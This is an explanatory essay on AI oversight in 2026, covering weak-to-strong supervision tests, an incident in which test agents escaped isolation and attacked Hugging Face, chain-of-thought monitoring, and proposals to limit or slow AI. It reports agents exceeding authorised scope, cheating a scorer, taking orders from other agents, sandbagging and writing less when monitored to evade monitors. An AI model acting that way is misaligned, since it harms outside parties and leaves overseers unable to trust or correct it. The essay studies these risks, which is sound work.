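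In those runs the AI researcher was much stronger than the model it was training. Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse, with Claude Sonnet 5 (156 on Epoch's index) training an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 (158). After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated test of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This experiment is the closest of these to a real step in a chain of overseers, but the gap was only two points, and the early version had already received some training in good behaviour. Chen and colleagues warn that their methods work only on failures that someone already knows how to measure, and there may be no test for a new or rare kind.

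AI models that do research may also struggle to judge whether an experiment is sound. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of research designs that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models often failed to pick the better design, even though they had a version without the flaw for comparison, which a real reviewer would not have.

### How far the results can be extended

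The 14 models Engels and colleagues tested had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so the widest possible gap was 274 points. That corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1 that users prefer the stronger model's answer. The success rates at 400 points are therefore extrapolations. If Son's "10,000 times smarter" meant odds of 10,000 to 1, the gap would be 1,600 points, nearly six times the range tested.

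Several curves can fit the same results within that range but diverge beyond it. Suppose an overseer's game rating rises by 100 points over the 274 general points tested. Another 1,600 general points would add about 584 points to its game rating if the line continues, but nothing if the overseer has already reached the flat part of the curve. The AIC can show which curve fits the existing data better, but not whether the line continues beyond that data.

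Burns and colleagues tested a much larger gap in computing power between the weak and strong models, a factor of about ten million. But their strongest model was GPT-4, which was not superhuman at most of its tasks, and people had already supplied the correct answers. The experiment is good evidence that a strong model can learn more than a weak teacher knows. It doesn't show what a model would learn if no person could tell whether its answers were right.

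Developers might avoid long extrapolations by testing each small step as they reach it. GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points more than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, a gap of eight or nine steps of the size that Chen and colleagues tested. OpenAI released the two models about 13 months apart, so at that pace developers would have about six weeks to test each step before reaching the next.

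## Are people in charge of the most capable systems of 2026?

AI developers could still stop their most capable systems in 2026. But some of those systems did things nobody had asked for, and staff sometimes took days or weeks to understand what was happening. The best-documented case is an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

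### Setting aims: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and use security flaws. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI kept the agents on isolated virtual computers and switched off some safeguards to see everything the models could do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents reached the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research network. No one had directed them to do this. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol.

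OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

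Most of the trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Stuck agents looked for a way to cheat the scoring software. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were produced.

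The agents were therefore still pursuing something close to the aim OpenAI had given them, which was to pass the test. OpenAI's training had also encouraged cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the attack, it found that this kind of cheating had become more common during training. Developers set a model's aims largely through rewards, and in this case they had rewarded behaviour they did not want.

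Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and instead collected access and information for the group. Bostrom expected intermediate goals like these to be useful for almost any final goal. The agents also took instructions from each other. One wrote that it should not harm real systems, but proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part and called the attack unethical.

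METR found that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task, so misunderstood instructions do not explain it. However, METR's inquiry had limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week of activity and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in tests by the UK's AISI, Astra completed a simulated attack on outside targets, which its task did not authorise, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often noted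 the task's limits in its reasoning and then exceeded them. It exceeded them much less often when the researchers told it that anything they had not listed was off limits.

Both results could be right, since a model may behave well in routine coding and badly in a hacking exercise. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from greater skill rather than greater willingness to attack.

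OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had failed to give the model the aims the company wanted, but staff noticed in time to veto the release.

### Judging: how chain-of-thought monitoring works

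OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring. A second AI model reads the notes in a reasoning model's chain of thought alongside its actions, looks for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage, and alerts a person if it finds something serious. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI now also uses software to look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, and AI investigators that can go through the full record to decide whether a person should intervene.

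The notes are useful because a model's reasoning often makes clear why it took an action. Copying a file, for example, may be routine maintenance or the first step of a theft. In July, one agent wrote that the attack it was helping with was "arguably unauthorized", but nobody saw the remark at the time because OpenAI was not running its monitors on those tests.

OpenAI later replayed the July records through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result probably overstates how well the system would handle an unfamiliar attack, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

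A monitor can read only what the model writes. If planning a theft takes 20 steps of reasoning, a model that can work out only one step before writing leaves 20 notes for the monitor, while a model that can work out ten leaves two. OpenAI recently changed the design of its models so they can think longer before producing each token of reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Business Today reports that Brockman said in November that chain-of-thought monitoring may become less effective as models do more computation without showing it.

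Developers also have a financial reason to choose models that are harder to monitor. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research which found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. OpenAI told its models to change their reasoning in particular ways and measured how often they succeeded. According to Financial Express, the results are for reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

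| Model | Followed instructions about its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model with this ability could leave incriminating thoughts out of its notes. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that it was being monitored. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only actions and no written reasoning.

Tests become less informative if a model can recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it knows it is being tested, and it recognises nine out of ten tests. Its testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests, a tenth of the real rate. A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could fail on purpose without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

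These results come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra deceives anyone in normal use. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. According to Inc. Russia, a later OpenAI study found that models with more control over their notes were not always better at getting past monitors. Still, if a future model tried to deceive its developers, they would be less likely to find out from its reasoning.

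People can sometimes check a result without following the reasoning. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that people must keep oversight of AI "forever". He also recalled that, with a month left to finish a computer chip, OpenAI's engineers used improvements from an AI model without first working out what it had changed. They had designed the chip so that they could verify the result with an exact test, and they read through the changes afterwards. There is no equivalent test of whether an agent has stayed within the spirit of its instructions.

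People also still lead most AI research, at least at Anthropic. The company reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason to treat them as approximate.

Oversight also depends on the people who do it. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Understanding AI reports that they had been trying to find out why the Hugging Face attack happened and were worried that the models' reasoning was becoming harder to read. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is, the remaining staff may now be more reluctant to report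 problems or talk to outside investigators.

### Stopping: pauses and delays

OpenAI stopped the model behind the Hugging Face attack only after the attack was over, according to the dates in the company's two accounts of the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet, and an internal team sees some of this |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents misusing OpenAI's network during a test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
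| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken over a shared service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
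| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another saved version from the same family of models |

The alert that led OpenAI to act came eleven days after the second escape, and the agents needed only five of those days to get into Hugging Face and finish there. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. METR found that activity dropped after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not say why they ended. OpenAI was able to stop the agents, but it acted too late to protect Hugging Face.

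Stopping them also took more than turning off one program. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages.

OpenAI later halted some of its most valuable work too. On 7 August it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and had paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it also paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks and delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. In September OpenAI paused training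 and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Anthropic was slower to make such a change. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic had just insisted that its safety measures were good enough to carry on. By the end of November, the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

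These pauses are good evidence that developers can still stop their systems, and that they will sometimes do so despite the drawbacks. But the developers controlled the computers those models ran on, and future agents may be harder to reach. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects that some agents' files will not be "in any single place that a human can pull the plug on" (quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*).

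### A fault to repair, or oversight falling behind?

Much of what went wrong in July has a known remedy. OpenAI can remove impossible tasks, isolate agents better and run its monitors on every test. It found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make the research model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied equally to every agent, about seven would have attacked instead of 700, though a break-in by just one could still have caused serious harm.

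OpenAI's response also became much faster. In September, another model in training used a configuration mistake to reach the internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

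However, better software would not have been enough in July, because people saw several of the warnings and did not understand them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The September escape shows that agents could still get out after OpenAI had strengthened its isolation, though monitors caught that escape quickly.

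More detailed investigations could help distinguish the two explanations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggests removing parts of that data to see how the model's behaviour changes. If a model trained without the rewarded cheating no longer attacked outside systems, the July behaviour would look like a training fault that OpenAI could correct. If it still did, the cause would be more general, and fixing particular tasks would not be enough.

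On present evidence, the July attack got as far as it did mostly because of bad configuration and weak security, and OpenAI's faster response in September suggests that it has fixed some of those failures. The decline in monitorability is harder to explain as a configuration mistake, because it comes partly from the way developers make models more capable. It also weakens the method that much of OpenAI's faster response depends on.

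## What do people propose if control cannot be assumed?

OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how capable AI may become because it has become harder to monitor. Others want to slow development, ban superintelligence, or build powerful systems that cannot act on their own. Musk expects people to lose control whatever they do, so he hopes AI systems will have good values.

### Limiting how far AI exceeds people

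On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman set out two principles in "People must remain in control of the future", a post on OpenAI's website. The first is a limit on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. This limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

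They don't think alignment alone would keep people in charge. Even if the AI is perfectly aligned, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." They do not explain how this would happen, but suppose a health minister asks a perfectly aligned system to reorganise a country's hospitals. It produces three plans of 100,000 pages, each with an honest two-page summary. The minister chooses from the summaries, but the system decided what went into them, and her staff cannot tell whether different summaries would have changed her mind. She set the aim and can still cancel the project, but she can no longer judge it, even though the system has done nothing wrong.

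Limiting a system's intelligence is a useful precaution because nobody can yet confirm that a system is perfectly aligned, and the more intelligent it is than people, the more they depend on an alignment they can't check. One could object that a perfectly aligned system would keep people in charge without a limit, since it would offer only plans they can follow if that is what they want. A limit would then be unnecessary, and people could die because it delayed new medicines. The off-switch game more directly supports Altman and Brockman's claim, because the robot had exactly the same goal as the human and still had a reason to stop deferring once her judgement was much worse than its own.

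OpenAI had already suggested limits in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which raised the idea of capping how much AI capability could grow each year. It also proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the largest projects and require audits. The 2026 post proposes limiting the gap between AI and people instead of the speed of progress, and it names no authority. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post also doesn't say where the first limit would be or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

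Pachocki had made a more specific proposal eight days earlier in his essay for OpenAI. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He thinks that as early as 2027 AI could produce a great many ideas for better pretraining, as OpenAI's models recently did in mathematics, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that he does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

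Suppose developers set the first limit at a log-perplexity of 0.70. A company whose model reached 0.70 would have to stop pretraining, but it could still make the finished system much more capable through later training, which perplexity doesn't capture. Dangerous abilities might also have appeared at 0.72, before the model reached the limit. These are good reasons for Pachocki to want other measurements too.

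A harder problem is that perplexity cannot express the first principle. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but even a small version of GPT-3 was better than people at predicting text. A perplexity limit could stop a new model from going too far beyond older models, but somebody would still have to judge how well people could oversee a model at that level. In practice, the limit would therefore depend mostly on the second principle's test of monitorability.

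Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes several people who welcomed Pachocki's essay. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around. Another METR employee, writing personally as Tenobrus, considers it a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. These reactions are clearer support for publishing the scores than for any particular limit.

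### Slowing down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as developers used it to help build its successors. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what agents could do outside their assigned task. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within 6 to 12 months misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

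His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether staff follow the company's stated safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November, Amodei turned to legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles:

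- Companies must assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, must test and audit models, and the authorities can block those that pose unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators get employee-like access.
- Companies wait roughly 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
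- Safety standards rise with a model's abilities, and the authorities can halt training or deployment if a company does not meet them.

The last principle resembles Altman and Brockman's second one, but Amodei says who would check and what would happen after a breach. Like them, he does not give the first threshold.

The waiting period would slow the cycle that Good described in 1965, in which each machine designs a better one. If a company finished training a model on 1 January, a 60-day wait would keep it from using that model to improve the next one until 2 March. The company could continue its research with older models, and people would have time to study the new model before it influenced its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for security and safety research.

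Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders cannot verify any of this. Anthropic is the only source for both the original and delayed start dates of its next training run, and it decides which research counts as safety work. Embedded evaluators could answer much of that objection if they could publish their findings without the company's approval. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate", and that by competing to build superintelligence Anthropic pushes other companies to do the same.

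International competition may be a bigger obstacle. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He calls a six-week delay substantial because US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By the same estimate, the extra year or two he hopes for could use up the whole lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Amodei wants to avoid that by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing model theft, but those measures may make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development.

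### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks.

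The statement reverses the burden of proof. Pachocki's proposal would let developers continue up to an agreed limit even if critics suspected danger, but the statement would require them to convince scientists and the public first. Countries already have a similar requirement for new medicines.

But a company can try a medicine on 50 volunteers before selling it to millions, and it's unclear what the equivalent would be for superintelligence. If scientists have to study a superintelligence before they can agree that it is safe, the first condition can never be met. Supporters can answer that in that case people should not build one, since an experiment on everyone is worse than no experiment. They could also point to methods that researchers can test on weaker systems first, although it's uncertain how far the results would apply to superintelligence.

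Enforcement would be difficult too. The statement calls for a ban on a level of ability, which inspectors can't determine by examining the computers used to train a model, so governments would probably have to restrict something inspectors can count. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an international halt, suggest in their 2025 book that the threshold for monitoring might have to be as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. A chip threshold would be easier to define than superintelligence, but it would affect many people who aren't trying to build superintelligence.

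### Accepting AI rule and shaping its values

Musk doubts that any of this can keep people in charge for long. He has said that if people make up 1% of all intelligence, it is difficult to imagine that they will be in charge of AI. He thinks they can instead make sure that AI has values that lead it to spread intelligence through the universe. His own AI company's mission is to understand the universe, and he has argued that a curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting.

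Curiosity is a weak protection. Biologists find mice interesting, but they keep them in cages and cut some of them open. An AI that wanted to study people might also be satisfied with a few thousand of them. Musk thinks people cannot stop AI, so he could reply that he has nothing better to offer. But developers paused their most capable systems in 2026, so it is too early to treat control as lost. People who still have control can correct an AI whose values turn out to be wrong.

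Hinton proposes protecting people more directly, through what the AI values. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that most AI mothers would not want to get rid of the instinct, because they would not want people to die. Bostrom's point about final goals would then work in people's favour, since a system that cares about people has a reason to keep caring. Hinton acknowledged that he did not know how to build such an instinct. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with the framing and said she wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

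OpenAI's training rewarded copied software, which shows how easily developers can teach a model something they did not intend. If they made a similar mistake when trying to give an AI maternal instincts, its tendency to keep a final goal would work against people. Hinton's support for the prohibition suggests he doesn't think developers are ready to try. His two positions are compatible, because people could forbid superintelligence until someone works out how to make it care about them.

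Son, who compares people with fish and household pets, is more relaxed. A pet can have a long and comfortable life in a house it doesn't run, and Son trusts that a very intelligent system would not be foolish enough to harm people.

Altman rejects this even if the pets do well. "I don't want to be a Labrador," he said, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. He wants people to keep making decisions, inventing things and shaping their own future. A Labrador may eat well and get excellent medical care, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it has puppies. Better evidence about AI would not settle this part of the disagreement, because it is about how much being in charge matters if someone else would look after you. People who would accept being looked after still have to worry about whether the AI will treat them well.

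### Building systems that do not act on their own

Bengio thinks developers can get many of the benefits of very capable AI without building agents, which are systems that pursue goals by taking actions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that account for the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, assigning probabilities to the possible answers instead of confidently giving just one. The system would have no goals in the world, so it would have nothing to gain from staying switched on.

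A Scientist AI could also act as a guard for agents. Before an agent did anything, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. Suppose the most likely theory, with a probability of 90%, gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. A second theory, with a probability of 10%, puts the chance at 20%. The overall probability is:

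0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

That is about 2.1%, so a guard with a limit of 1% would block the action, even though the action is safe under the most likely theory. Using several theories makes the guard more cautious than a system that acts on its best guess. But people still have to define "serious harm", and the guard fails if all its theories are wrong.

Critics object that it is easy to turn a system that answers questions into an agent. A simple program could ask it which action is most likely to make money, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Companies would have a reason to do this, because an agent that books a flight is more useful than an adviser that explains how to book one. Bengio's method therefore needs rules against such conversions, or at least a guard that companies cannot remove. LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025, is trying to build a Scientist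 AI, but nobody knows yet whether one can match the abilities of agents.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes such rules in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines the danger as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program is highly intelligent in only one field, and AlphaFold predicts protein structures without running a laboratory. He would allow tools like these but not systems that are very strong in all three.

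To enforce this, he would limit computing power. No company could use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model, or run one at more than 10²⁰ calculations a second. At that maximum speed, 10²⁷ calculations would take about 116 days. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine the three properties, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

The caps are easier to check than perplexity, since large data centres use a lot of electricity and few companies make the chips. However, the caps would gradually lose their effect as developers learned to get more from each calculation, the trend Tenobrus mentions. Governments could lower the caps each year to compensate, if they could measure the improvement. The proposal has also become harder to adopt since Aguirre made it, because companies now sell agents that write software and use the internet,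 and customers would resist giving them up.

### Raising human abilities

People could also try to narrow the gap by increasing human abilities. Altman and Brockman's limit would rise as those abilities grow, and Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink partly so that people could keep up with AI by merging with it. Altman also co-founded a brain-interface company, Merge Labs, which has OpenAI as an investor.

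Education is the best-tested way to raise mental ability. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of schooling raised IQ by about one to five points. The total gain is limited because people can't keep adding years of school.

Genetic selection is slower. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using the genetic predictors of the time, would yield a gain of about 2.5 IQ points over the average embryo. Better predictors could raise that figure. But a child born in 2027 would not finish school until the mid-2040s, and METR estimates doubling times of months for AI progress.

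Brain implants have so far restored abilities that patients had lost, rather than raising anyone above the normal range. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. A faster connection might not help healthy people much. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human thought and action run at only about 10 bits a second, across tasks from typing to solving a Rubik's cube. If they are right, a person would still limit the speed of the combined system even with a perfect link to a computer.

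AI itself is the most plausible source of a quick improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people become more capable when they use better tools, and the debate experiments show that AI can help some judges reach better decisions. But Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments predate today's models, and better-designed tools might change the result. Still, the evidence so far suggests that AI tools help least in the situation that matters here, where the system is more capable than the people who need to know when to overrule it.

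### Losing influence without any system disobeying

Most of these proposals assume that people lose control because a system escapes, seizes power or becomes impossible to understand. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose influence through ordinary decisions about whom to employ and trust, even if every AI system did what its users asked.

The argument starts from why institutions serve people at all. Voters and customers can state what they want, but institutions also depend on people. A company needs workers, who can strike. A government needs taxpayers to fund it and soldiers willing to follow its orders. In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions, so a government that let its people become poor and sick would soon run short of money. If AI systems did most of the work and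 AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would have less reason to look after people. Governments that live on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens, which is some evidence for this mechanism.

Competition could drive the change even if nobody wanted it. Suppose an insurer's AI makes 100,000 decisions a year, and having a person review each one costs $20, or $2 million in total. If the AI makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 decisions, at $50,000 each, the mistakes cost only $500,000. Even if the reviews would have caught every mistake, the insurer saves money by ending them, and a rival that keeps them has to charge more. A few years later, neither company may employ anyone who could judge the decisions. Their managers could still switch the AI off, but they couldn't run the business without it.

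Losses in one area can also speed up losses in another. People with less economic power find it harder to influence laws, and companies that gain from automation can spend more lobbying for rules that favour it. Kulveit and colleagues think these losses could be permanent, and that people might eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

One objection is that AI systems have owners. If the systems obey, shareholders and officials stay in charge, and the outcome is inequality among people, which societies have dealt with before. Citizens could also ask their own AI advisers how to protect their interests. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that owners face the same pressure as the insurer. An owner who regularly overrules a better decision-maker falls behind competitors who do not. Good advice does not remove that pressure, because a person may understand the problem and still have too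 much to lose by acting alone. This reply is strongest where competition is fierce and mistakes do little harm. It applies less to courts and parliaments, which have no more efficient rivals that could take over their work.

Neither a limit on how far AI exceeds people nor a ban on superintelligence would prevent this, because an AI system can replace a worker by being equally good and cheaper. Amodei's waiting period would give governments more time to respond, but it applies to AI companies and would not change the insurer's calculation. A system with good values might warn its users that they were giving too much away, but not stop them. Officials could get used to approving whatever a Scientist AI recommended, even though it would take no actions itself. Of these proposals, Aguirre's limits come closest to preventing this outcome, since replacing people across a whole economy would probably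 take systems that are autonomous, general and intelligent at once.

The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported on 4 November that Altman had objected, in a post, to a future in which people only do the tasks that AI considers worth rewarding. Business Today reports that he and Brockman strongly oppose a gradual handover of control, and that he thinks preventing one means dealing with competitive pressure and with both accidental and intentional transfers of control. However, their two principles apply to AI developers, not to the companies and governments that hand decisions over to AI.

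Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for those institutions. Researchers could track how much influence people have over the economy and the state, as statisticians track unemployment. Governments could tax the income that AI generates, reserve certain decisions for people, and restrict what AI systems may own. People could have AI delegates that represent their interests in negotiations too complicated for them to follow. A country that did these things alone might lose business to others, so the measures, like a slowdown, would need some international agreement. They would also be easier to pass while governments still depend on voters.
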